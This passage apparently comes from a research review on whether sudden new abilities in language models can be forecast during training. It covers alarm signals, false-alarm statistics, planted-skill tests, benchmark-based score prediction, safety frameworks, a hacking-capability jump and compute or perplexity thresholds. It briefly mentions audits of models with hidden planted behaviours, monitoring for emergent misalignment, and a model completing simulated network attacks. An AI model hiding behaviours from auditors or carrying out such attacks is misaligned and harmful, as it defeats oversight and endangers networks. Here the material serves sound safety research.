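These successes were partly luck, because neither change affected the pace of training much. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and event grew by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size increased it by a factor of 2.35. The ratio of the alarm step to the event step was steadier, with a median of 0.843 and a range of 0.739 to 0.898 across 80 runs. Howe's new rule therefore places the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,000, that means an event between steps 5,550 and 6,800, most likely near 5,950. The event fell within the predicted interval in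 all 5 runs at a new learning rate, but the intervals are about four times as wide as the original ones. Howe cannot yet explain why the ratio is so stable.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, also found a similar ratio in public models, using five Pythia models to estimate that induction forms 1.241 times as late as the previous-token head. With that ratio fixed, forecasts of when induction would form in six other models were all within 25%, with a median error of 5%. Using random heads as the precursor gave errors of about 42%. However, five of the six were Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, and Howe found that Pythia models of several sizes all learned induction at about 2.1 billion tokens, so predicting the same token count for every Pythia model might have worked about as well.

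The evidence for accurate forecasts in individual runs covers one skill in two-layer models and comes from one author, Howe, who used a single consumer graphics card. Howe posted the predictions in a public code repository before the runs but did not register them with a third party.

### A language built to fool the alarm

The previous-token alarm never went off in the negative runs, partly because the previous-token head was useless there. Howe therefore built a "trap" language in which the head is useful even without repetition, so it forms whether or not induction can. In ten runs on this language with induction blocked, the alarm went off falsely every time, between steps 650 and 4,400.

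Howe repaired the alarm by sounding it only when the previous-token head and a small early improvement at copying are present at the same checkpoint. The joint alarm did not go off in any of the ten blocked runs, or in the ten runs without repetition in the first language. It correctly ranked the ten trap-language runs that did learn induction by when they learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

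The joint alarm worked surprisingly well, given that early copying did not help predict timing in the first language. In the trap language, the head probably forms early for separate reasons, so copying may provide most of the information about timing there. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the joint alarm would work equally well in a third language.

Howe removed the false alarms with a second signal that is itself a test of copying. The fix therefore relied on more knowledge of the skill, which is discouraging for abilities no one has named. Even with that knowledge, the false-alarm rate remains uncertain. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 manufactured negatives for the correctly constructed alarm, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

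### Why quiet alarms fail when the recipe changes

The other half of Howe's work used 466 runs of grokking, with transformers learning modular arithmetic and simpler networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. In some runs Howe changed the training recipe, for example by holding the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) fixed. Howe's companion paper, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), reports that the best version of this change made every network generalise, a median of 8.6 times sooner.

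An alarm that combined several signals worked well on the digit task as long as the recipe stayed similar. It gave a median notice of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation, with no false alarms in the blocked runs. When Howe set the alarm using only ordinary runs and tested it on runs with a changed recipe, most of this notice disappeared.

The alarm failed because of the features it used to reject networks that look as if they are about to generalise but never do. One such feature was the weight norm, which had to be in a certain range before networks in ordinary runs generalised. With the new recipe, networks generalised at norms where ordinary ones never did, so the alarm rejected real cases too. An alarm based on the norm alone had a median lead of zero.

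A simpler probe, which measured only what the network's hidden states represented, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of notice after the change, but it tended to give false alarms in look-alike runs. Howe got a better compromise by combining this probe with a range for the norm taken from earlier research on the mechanism instead of fitted to the ordinary runs. The combination gave 12,400 steps of notice and missed no events, but it again required knowing how the transition works.

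Thresholds set on the arithmetic task did not work on the digits task, nor did thresholds set on the digits work on arithmetic. In one set of arithmetic runs, no alarm could stay under the 5% limit, because the blocked networks showed more signs of progress than the successful ones did before generalising. A developer who calibrates an alarm on the last model therefore can't assume it will work on the next one, especially if the training recipe has changed.

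### A lead of 34,200 steps that disappeared

Howe also tested a label-free spectral probe, which is the same general type of signal as effective dimension. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, more than any other alarm in the study. Howe then ran a confirmation test with rules fixed in advance, and the probe raised false alarms in new blocked runs. Within individual runs, it was mostly detecting the experimenter's intervention.

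An intervention that changes both a network's internal geometry and the time at which it generalises creates a correlation between the two. A probe that only detects the intervention will then seem to predict the timing, even if it carries no information about when an untouched network will generalise. Geometric signals such as Xu's commutator defect, which also seemed to predict generalisation long in advance, need the same confirmation.

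Label-free signals also did poorly in a larger comparison. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained image models on synthetic pictures whose shape and energy were known exactly. In 28 of 41 runs, the models' internal states abruptly lost part of this information, while the training loss kept falling and RankMe kept rising, which both suggested progress. Kakati then applied three standard change-detection methods to eleven label-free signals. Even the best combinations of method and signal, chosen in hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the start of the decline in only 9 of the 26 cases scored. They also raised false alarms in two to seven of the 13 runs without a decline, depending on the signal.

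One signal, LiDAR, did much better because of a mistake. It measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread over the directions of a model's internal states, and Kakati had accidentally grouped images that had the same energy but different shapes. With these groups, LiDAR caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines with at most one false alarm, while with ordinary groups it caught at most one decline. Building the better groups required knowing which properties the model was supposed to learn. These events were losses rather than new abilities, but the result is unusually direct evidence of how much an alarm can depend on such knowledge.

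Unlabelled signals can still give good warnings of an event that someone has defined. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) tested two alarms that used only past training loss to predict loss spikes in transformers learning modular addition. With thresholds fixed beforehand, one alarm warned of 22 of the 23 spikes in the 500 steps before each one, and the other warned of all 23. Both raised 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps, so a false alarm would fall in any given 500-step window only about 11% of the time, and the forecasts were far better than chance. Even so, a run of a million steps would produce 244 false alarms at that rate. A loss spike is also not a capability, and it is easy to recognise once it happens.

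### Half a million looks

Someone who doesn't know what ability to expect has to watch many signals, which makes false alarms much more common. Suppose a developer tracks 500 signals at 1,000 checkpoints, and each signal has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm at each checkpoint. Those 500,000 readings would produce about 500 false alarms. If the run also contains 20 real transitions and the monitor detects all of them, about 96% of its alarms are still false.

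Correlation between the signals doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them come in bunches. Bunched false alarms are easier to handle but also more convincing, because 30 signals that jump together look like a real change. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) describes the general problem that researchers cannot control the number of false discoveries over time if they test each hypothesis without regard to how many others they test.

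A stricter threshold can help. The developer could keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole run to 5% by setting the false-alarm rate at one in 10 million per look. If the noise follows a bell curve, this means raising the threshold from about 3.1 to 5.2 standard deviations, which a strong signal could still exceed. But training signals often jump for ordinary reasons, such as a change in the learning rate, so a bell curve may badly underestimate how often large values occur. Checking a rate of one in 10 million directly would take far more past data than most developers have.

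*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) develops detectors that don't assume a bell curve. They accumulate evidence of a change and sound an alarm when it reaches a level A. If nothing has changed, the probability of an alarm within the first m looks is at most m/A. To limit that probability to 5% over 1,000 looks, A has to be 20,000. If 500 separate detectors share the 5% limit, each needs an A of 10 million. The guarantee applies only if the developer has correctly described what "no change" can look like. Nearly everything changes all the time in a training run, so the developer would first need to define ordinary drift.

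Searching for a good signal creates a similar problem before monitoring starts. If researchers compare 500 meaningless signals with the timing of an event in ten runs, the best one will typically have a rank correlation above 0.8. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, found this kind of inflation in anomaly-detection scores. A random detector run once rarely came close to the best real detectors on any of the newer scores, but some of those scores became misleading when researchers could run it many times and report the best result. Howe's rule of finalizing the alarm before fresh runs prevents this, provided researchers don't repeat the final test until one version passes.

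### What counts as a hit?

Even if an alarm's error rate is acceptable, scoring it requires a definition of success. Lyu describes a popular scoring rule for anomaly detection under which random alarms scored nearly perfectly. The rule counted one alarm anywhere in an abnormal period as detecting the whole period, so random alarms could easily hit long periods by luck.

Earthquake researchers have faced the same question for decades. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, note that an alarm covering every place and time will never miss an earthquake but is useless. They also tested a trivial rule that, after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, predicts another at least as large within 50 kilometres and 21 days. The rule predicted about 5% of earthquakes, and a standard test put the probability of doing so well by chance below 0.1%. It passed because earthquakes come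 in clusters, which the test's model of chance ignored. Luen and Stark therefore recommend comparing a forecaster with simple rules like this one on the earthquakes that actually happened.

When the abilities aren't named in advance, a forecaster's score depends heavily on how large a change has to be to count. Suppose a training run has 100 sudden changes, scattered at random over 100,000 steps, and an alarm is right if a change follows within 2,000 steps. An average window of that length contains two changes, so an alarm sounded at random is right 86% of the time. If only the five largest changes count, a random alarm is right only about 10% of the time. A forecaster who is right nine times out of ten has therefore shown great skill if only those five count, but almost none if all 100 do.

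The simple rules would also have to account for clustering. If many abilities form early in training, or one after another, a rule that predicts another change whenever one has just occurred could do well. A label-free signal would have to beat both this rule and random alarms.

The same warning can count as an error when checkpoints are scored individually and as a success when whole runs are scored. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports five false positives (2.0%) at the checkpoint level. Each came in a run that later crossed the danger threshold, so someone scoring whole runs could call them early warnings. This ambiguity is manageable when a test shows when the danger arrives, but there is no such test for an ability no one has specified.

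### A test with planted skills

To get around this problem, one team could plant a skill in some training runs and block it in matched runs, while a second team makes the forecasts. The second team would see the logs and checkpoints during training, but wouldn't know what the skill was or how it would be tested. It could raise only one alarm per run, with a stated time window. The first team would then test for the skill, measure the lead times and count the alarms in the blocked runs.

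Comparing matched runs also controls for the other abilities a model learns, because both runs in a pair would learn most of them. The forecasters could then say which run was about to gain an extra skill. Someone guessing would be right half the time, and with 20 pairs would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

The blocked runs have to look like the others, because otherwise forecasters could detect the unusual documents instead of the coming ability, as Howe's spectral probe detected an intervention. Dong's experiments suggest a way to do this. When repeated passages were mixed into ordinary text, a 70-million-parameter model never learned induction if the passages made up 26% or less of the mixture (0 of 12 runs), but usually did at 28% (4 of 5). The two runs of a pair could therefore have almost the same data but different abilities. Dong also made induction appear after a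 chosen step in 10 of 10 runs by raising the share of repeated passages at that step. For a different skill, the first team would have to find the threshold in trial runs. It also couldn't wait too long to raise the share, because models that had trained on other data past a certain point never learned induction.

Matched runs are possible in models of a useful size. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B with extra documents chosen by coin flip, keeping the rest of the data in the same order and using the developer's official run as the control. This stage covers 50 billion tokens, just over 1% of the 4 trillion in the main stage, so repeating it takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. The study tested whether a model shows signs of having seen particular documents and did not try to forecast an ability. The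 learning rate also falls to zero during this stage, which may leave less room for a sudden transition than earlier training would.

If the forecasters found nothing, researchers would also need to check whether they could have found anything. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) checked this for a different negative result by adding an artificial signal of known strength to the data and repeating the whole analysis. The analysis could detect a signal of about 0.71 on its scale, while the real data showed only 0.09, so a real effect weaker than the artificial signal could have gone unnoticed. Adding a similar signal to the logs of a planted-skill test would help researchers tell whether the method is useless or the skill was too small for it to detect.

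Teams have already searched for planted behaviours without knowing what they were. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, contains models that have hidden behaviours for auditors to find. But these auditors examine finished models, so they can take as long as they like and don't have to predict when anything will happen.

A first test could use existing models instead of training new ones. Howe argues that public checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual runs because each configuration has only one run. But Baherwani and colleagues compared small Pythia models across ten seeds, and some never learned to repeat a string. Those models are natural negative runs with the same recipe. Their checkpoints are too far apart to test forecasts of induction, but might be close enough for abilities that appear later. It would be hard to tell whether the unsuccessful models were blocked or only needed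 more training, so a reliable false-alarm rate would still require manufactured negatives.

Researchers have planted skills in models, blocked skills from forming, compared matched training runs, and searched for hidden behaviours without knowing what they were. Apparently nobody has combined these methods to test whether forecasters can predict an unknown ability in a language model while it trains. Howe thinks the most practical next step for large developers is to build a library of training runs in which particular abilities are blocked. These developers usually train each big model only once, so they have no comparable run in which the ability could not form.

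## Can an untested ability be inferred from tested ones?

Developers can compare test scores across many models, as well as measure losses, curvature and hidden states inside a single network. These scores follow patterns. For example, a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming too. If the patterns are regular enough, a developer can estimate a model's score on a test without running the test. Such estimates are often good, but they can miss an ability that develops separately from the rest, and they can't be made until someone has described the task.

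### A few factors behind many scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The paper used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores on which the models differ most. The first combination, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%, so three numbers per model held almost as much information as the eight scores.

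To predict a new task, they assumed that accuracy depends on a weighted sum of these three factors:

accuracy ≈ σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c).

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ describe the model, while the weights w and the constant c describe the task. The function σ is a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1. Ruan and colleagues estimated the weights from weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. They tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and compared the results with predictions based only on the amount of computation used in training. The typical errors on the stronger models, in points out of 100, were:

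| Task | Prediction from training computation | Prediction from the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

In May 2024 they also published their fitted curves for abilities that had seemed to jump suddenly, and they report that these curves accurately predicted the performance of models released over the next four months.

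However, the tasks were untested only on the stronger models. To estimate the weights for subtraction, Ruan and colleagues needed the weaker models' scores on subtraction, including some above chance. They also compared finished models, and say the method does not carry over directly to pretraining.

### What the remainder can hide

A simplified example shows when this kind of prediction works. Suppose that scores on a test average 50 across models, with a standard deviation of 20, and that

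score = 50 + 20 · (a·G + b·C + r).

G is a model's general ability and C is how far it leans towards coding, both in standard deviations from the average model. The weights a and b belong to the test. The remainder, r, is whatever affects this test but not the others. If G, C and r are unrelated, the two shared factors account for a² + b² of the variance. A model with G = 2 and C = −1 would have these predicted scores on two imaginary tests:

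| Test | a | b | Variance from shared factors | Predicted score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90% | 80 | 6 |
| Rhyming | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10% | 60 | 19 |

Guessing 50 for every model would typically be wrong by 20 points, so the factors help a lot in predicting algebra and hardly at all in predicting rhyming. The forecaster can at least see from earlier models that rhyming is hard to predict.

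Forecasts are more misleading for an ability that depends on its own late-forming mechanism. Suppose every model so far has scored between 1% and 3% on a code-breaking test. The fitted weights will be close to zero, and the forecast for the next model will be about 2%, with an apparent error of roughly one percentage point. If that model then forms the mechanism and scores 70%, the whole gain is in the remainder, which the other scores did not predict. The forecast had looked reliable because the errors on past models were small.

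Shared factors can explain most of the variance across a set of tests and still explain none of it on one of them. If they explain 98% of the variance on each of 99 tests and none on the hundredth, the average is still about 97%.

### Newer models and harder cases

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, covering less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores from each model's general level, each benchmark's difficulty and two shared factors. When they hid known scores, BenchPress estimated them with a median error of 4.6 points.

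They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only results from earlier models and a few of the new model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known result, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that improvement is automatic, because they counted the known results as predictions with zero error. Still, a developer who has run five tests can get a useful estimate of the results of many others.

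The conditions that made BenchPress less accurate are likely to apply to a novel ability. Errors grew when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the benchmarks most correlated with the one they were predicting, and when they used only much older models to predict new ones. A novel ability may have no closely related benchmark, and it would appear first in the newest models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that the two-factor pattern describes the current table and might not hold for future models.

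Researchers face a related problem when they estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a few of its questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested such methods on models stronger than those used to fit them. All but one of the methods did worse than averaging the results on a random sample of questions.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examines which tasks are hard to predict, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. Kearns left out one task at a time and derived the factors from the other 18. He estimated the weights for the omitted task from the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The factor method of Ruan and colleagues had a mean squared error of 1.47 on a log-odds scale, compared with 3.56 for predictions from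 model size.

Two tasks produced more than half of the factor method's total error. One was to work out when a person could have been free during the day (error 10.1), and the other was to work out who is telling the truth in a chain of statements (5.5). The error was only 0.09 on a task about reading a table of penguins. Kearns's own method, which includes model size explicitly, reduced the errors on those two tasks to 5.9 and 4.8. Its average error was also lower, at 1.16, but the difference was not statistically significant.

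The failure on the free-time task may be a real example of the code-breaking problem. Kearns found a factor that was present mostly in the largest models and mattered most for tasks that require several steps and keeping track of a situation, including the free-time task. Testing models that have little of this factor would show little about how it affects the score.

Kearns also argues that the main factor in such studies mostly reflects model size. Larger models do better on most tasks, so many scores are predictable when the comparison includes both small and large models. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation is probably more relevant when a developer compares models of similar size.

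Other researchers also find that general performance is easier to predict than particular abilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes earlier work on BIG-Bench in which training computation predicted the overall score but not the scores on individual tasks. *AI Cartography* (2026) reports that the general factor improves strongly with model size, while factors specific to one benchmark improve unevenly or hardly at all. It recommends publishing separate curves for the performance that the general factor doesn't explain.

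Those leftovers could reveal a new ability that nobody has named. If scores on several unrelated tests rose together by more than general ability predicts, the models might have gained an ability that all of those tests use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest watching for a third factor as their table grows. But this method would detect an ability only after it had raised scores on existing tests, and probably only after several models had it.

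Much of the remaining work improves the statistics. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an earlier method fit and predicted poorly because it used a separate coefficient for every pair of model family and benchmark. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts scores from models' stored answers, even when different models have answered different questions. Researchers can therefore use more of the existing data, but the method still relies on answers that models have already given.

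### The order in which models learn skills

Scores from finished models don't show when an ability appears during training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied when abilities appear using 91 tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were composites that chained simple operations together. One composite turns "run" into "RUNNING" by adding the ending and then converting the word to uppercase.

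Researchers proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that models learn skills in a stable order, with the parts of a composite task before the whole. They tested it by running tasks on about 20 checkpoints per model. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a task as learned once accuracy passed 80%.

The models learned the tasks in a fairly consistent order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though some of the models had trained on very different data. Copying came early, translation later and multi-step arithmetic later still. Some of this agreement is about which tasks were too hard to learn, because the researchers ranked all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last.

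The result also depends on what counts as learning. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed share of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and the correlation for one pair was below 0.1. They prefer an absolute threshold because a weak model can reach 80% of its own best score without being able to do the task. That is a sensible reason, but the lower correlations mean that models are much less alike in when they start to improve at a task than in when they become competent at it, and the start matters more for early warning.

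Composites usually appeared no earlier than either of their parts (54 of 76 cases), but 19 appeared before one part and 3 before both. The 54 include ties, which are likely with so few checkpoints. The three that appeared before both parts all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites used single words, so the part may have been harder than what the composite required. Minniti and colleagues had also seen networks learn combined tasks before their parts, when the combined tasks were more common in the data.

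### Predicting a learning curve from its neighbours

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task changed over training without using that task's scores. For each task, they averaged the model's internal state just before it answered. They then estimated the missing accuracy at each checkpoint as a weighted sum of the accuracies on other tasks at the same checkpoint, with weights that depended on how similar the tasks' averages were.

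For 26 composite tasks, the average R² between predicted and actual curves was 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points. In OLMo-2 7B, the prediction for translating French words into English capitals was off by less than 2 points on average. For translating English words into French capitals, the error was about 7 points and R² was only 0.51.

When Liu and colleagues used only the simple tasks as neighbours, the error rose in every model, by 13.5 points on average. R² changed much less, and rose in two models. R² here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape can score well even if it is much too high or too low. The simple tasks therefore gave some indication of when a composite task would improve, but poorly predicted how well the model would do it.

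The method fills in a missing curve using the other tasks' scores from the same checkpoint, so it does not forecast later scores. A developer might get a forecast by using curves from an earlier model, since the order of learning is similar across models, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. They do suggest using their tasks to see whether a new model is ahead of or behind the usual schedule.

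A harder problem is that Liu and colleagues calculated each task's internal state only from questions the model had answered correctly. If a model can't yet do a task, it has no correct answers, so the method can't place that task among the others. They also left out tasks on which accuracy barely changed. These were composites that involved reversing a word, and accuracy on them usually stayed at zero throughout training. The study therefore didn't test whether the method can distinguish a task on which accuracy is about to jump from one on which it will stay at zero.

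### Someone still has to write the task down

All these methods help with abilities that people can describe but haven't fully tested. A developer with a list of 1,000 tasks could run 50, estimate the rest and then test the ones where the estimate is uncertain or the stakes are high. BenchPress can help choose them, since it also estimates how reliable each prediction is. The median error was 1.8 points on the 20% of its predictions that it rated most reliable. But that rating also comes from past scores, so it could be wrong about an ability that no past model had.

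BenchPress can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. They mention other work in which language models predict scores from a written description alone, but someone still has to write the description. In their own test, GPT-5.5 predicted scores with a median error of 3.5 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points without them. The names may have helped it recall published results, which would not exist for a new task.

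Combining tasks automatically can extend the list beyond what people have thought of individually. The 53 simple tasks of Liu and colleagues could form 2,756 ordered pairs. Many would make no sense, but others would be tasks nobody had considered, with answers a program could check. Tests based on a single piece of text could easily add more. This approach can reveal unexpected combinations of known operations, but it will not produce an operation missing from the original list.

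The table has no scores for an ability that nobody has thought of. Ruan and colleagues, for example, used weaker models to predict fairly accurately how much stronger ones would improve on mathematics problems by writing out their steps. They could do this only after other researchers had discovered the technique, because before then nobody had scores with and without the steps to compare. Open-ended testing on realistic tasks might have led someone to it sooner, but a better statistical model of the existing scores would not have.

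## How much warning do developers and regulators get of abilities they did not expect?

Developers mainly decide whether a model is safe to release by testing it for dangerous abilities they have listed in advance. They usually get some warning of an ability on the list, although it can still appear earlier or be much stronger than they expected. They may learn about an unlisted ability only when someone comes across it in the finished model.

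### Named risks, thresholds and tests

The lists are part of the companies' safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will handle catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use these documents to name the abilities that would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. One such ability is helping people with basic technical knowledge make and use biological weapons. To test for it, evaluators could ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

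*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies write "if-then" rules. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, safeguards must reach a corresponding level, and if they can't, the company should pause development or deployment. In an invented example, if a model raises novices' success rate at a harmful task from 10% to 30%, its filters must block 99% of requests for help with that task before the company can release it. Writing such a rule requires a named ability, a test and a threshold, so it relies on much the same knowledge as the warning signals for known skills.

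Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk identification, one of four areas they scored, covers how well a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.

| Company | Overall score | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
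| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on the criterion for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions testing for "emerging risks". But no company commits to a process for finding them. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for choosing which risks to track, but one criterion is that a risk should be measurable, which excludes abilities that nobody has thought of.

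These scores describe written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Stelling and colleagues didn't count practices that companies describe only elsewhere, and they scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The commitments still matter, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Failing to look for unknown risks violates a framework only if the company committed to looking for them.

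Public safety tests have a similar gap. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 benchmarks by whether people were aware of a risk and how well they understood it. Of these, 170 test for familiar failures in fixed ways, such as using a set list of prompts to see whether a model will produce harmful text. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that people anticipate but don't fully understand. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers usually ignore, and only two look for behaviour that nobody foresaw. That last number is low partly because a benchmark is normally a fixed set of questions about something its makers had in mind. The count also leaves out exploratory testing that never becomes a benchmark.

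### Claude Mythos Preview

Frameworks commonly name hacking as a risk, yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview still came as a surprise. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. It considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been building progressively harder hacking tests since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

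On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The improvement therefore looks more sudden if we count only complete attacks, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, but complete attacks are what defenders have to worry about. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI gave the model network access and told it to attack, and there were no active defenders or penalties for setting off alerts.

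Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extending the trend would have expected a model this good in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 given the uncertainty.

Mythos Preview showed a clear jump in writing exploits, the code or inputs that take advantage of a known flaw. It is less clear how much better it was at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and produced four false positives. People who knew that models were getting better at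 hacking could therefore still have been wrong about which part of it would improve most.

The choice of checkpoint and test also hid some of the jump. Testers ran some early evaluations on an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend, so those results may have understated the April version by roughly four months of progress. Models were also already close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks used for the first comparisons. The gap became clear later on harder benchmarks, and Epoch AI published its estimate 65 days after Anthropic's announcement.

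Even when a model failed a test, the result was not reassuring for long. AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on controlling industrial equipment. By June, Epoch AI was citing an AISI result in which the April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

People had expected models to become better at hacking, so the surprise was the size and timing of the improvement. A task-agnostic alarm could help with this kind of surprise even without identifying what was changing, because most of the tests already existed and the alarm would only have had to prompt someone to rerun them on a newer checkpoint. Apparently nobody has published measurements showing whether any signal that could trigger such an alarm changed while Mythos Preview was training.

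### Testing on a schedule

Developers can also rerun their tests at fixed intervals without waiting for an alarm. They can set the interval in time or computation, and the choice makes a large difference late in training.

Suppose a training run uses computation at a steady rate for 90 days, and the developer tests the model each time its total computation doubles. If the last two tests fall on days 45 and 90, an ability that appears on day 50 would go unnoticed for 40 days. If the developer tests only when the total has quadrupled, the gap before the last test is more than 67 days. Testing every ten days would limit the delay to ten days but require nine rounds of tests. Testing at each doubling is reasonable if most changes happen early, but it can leave abilities that form late undetected for weeks.

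Frequent testing can shorten the delay for a known ability but can't reveal one that none of the tests measures.

Regulators use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation, but most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less, according to its chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models. He also says that relying on it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25.

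The figures don't show that Mythos Preview would have fallen below the higher threshold. backslashN (2026) notes in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's figure includes training after pretraining, but a reply points out that the figure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may use more.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in just over two years, so even a tenfold reduction in the threshold would soon be out of date. A lower threshold also covers more models that pose little danger. The amount of computation is at most a reason to examine a model, since it rises steadily during training whether or not the model is about to learn something new.

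### A threshold based on loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss. He proposes perplexity limits that companies would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Pachocki also expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own data. He doesn't know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes this passage and objects that log-perplexity isn't comparable between companies. Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers log-perplexity because it is the average loss per token. For example,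 a passage with a total loss of 100 nats averages 1.0 over 100 tokens but 0.77 over 130.

Developers and regulators may have little time to prepare while models cross the log-perplexity range of 0.68 to 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's best models would take about eleven months to cross the range at the earlier rate, but about 47 days at the later one. The later rate is uncertain because it comes from few models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the measurement produced the shape of the curve, although he doubts this, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

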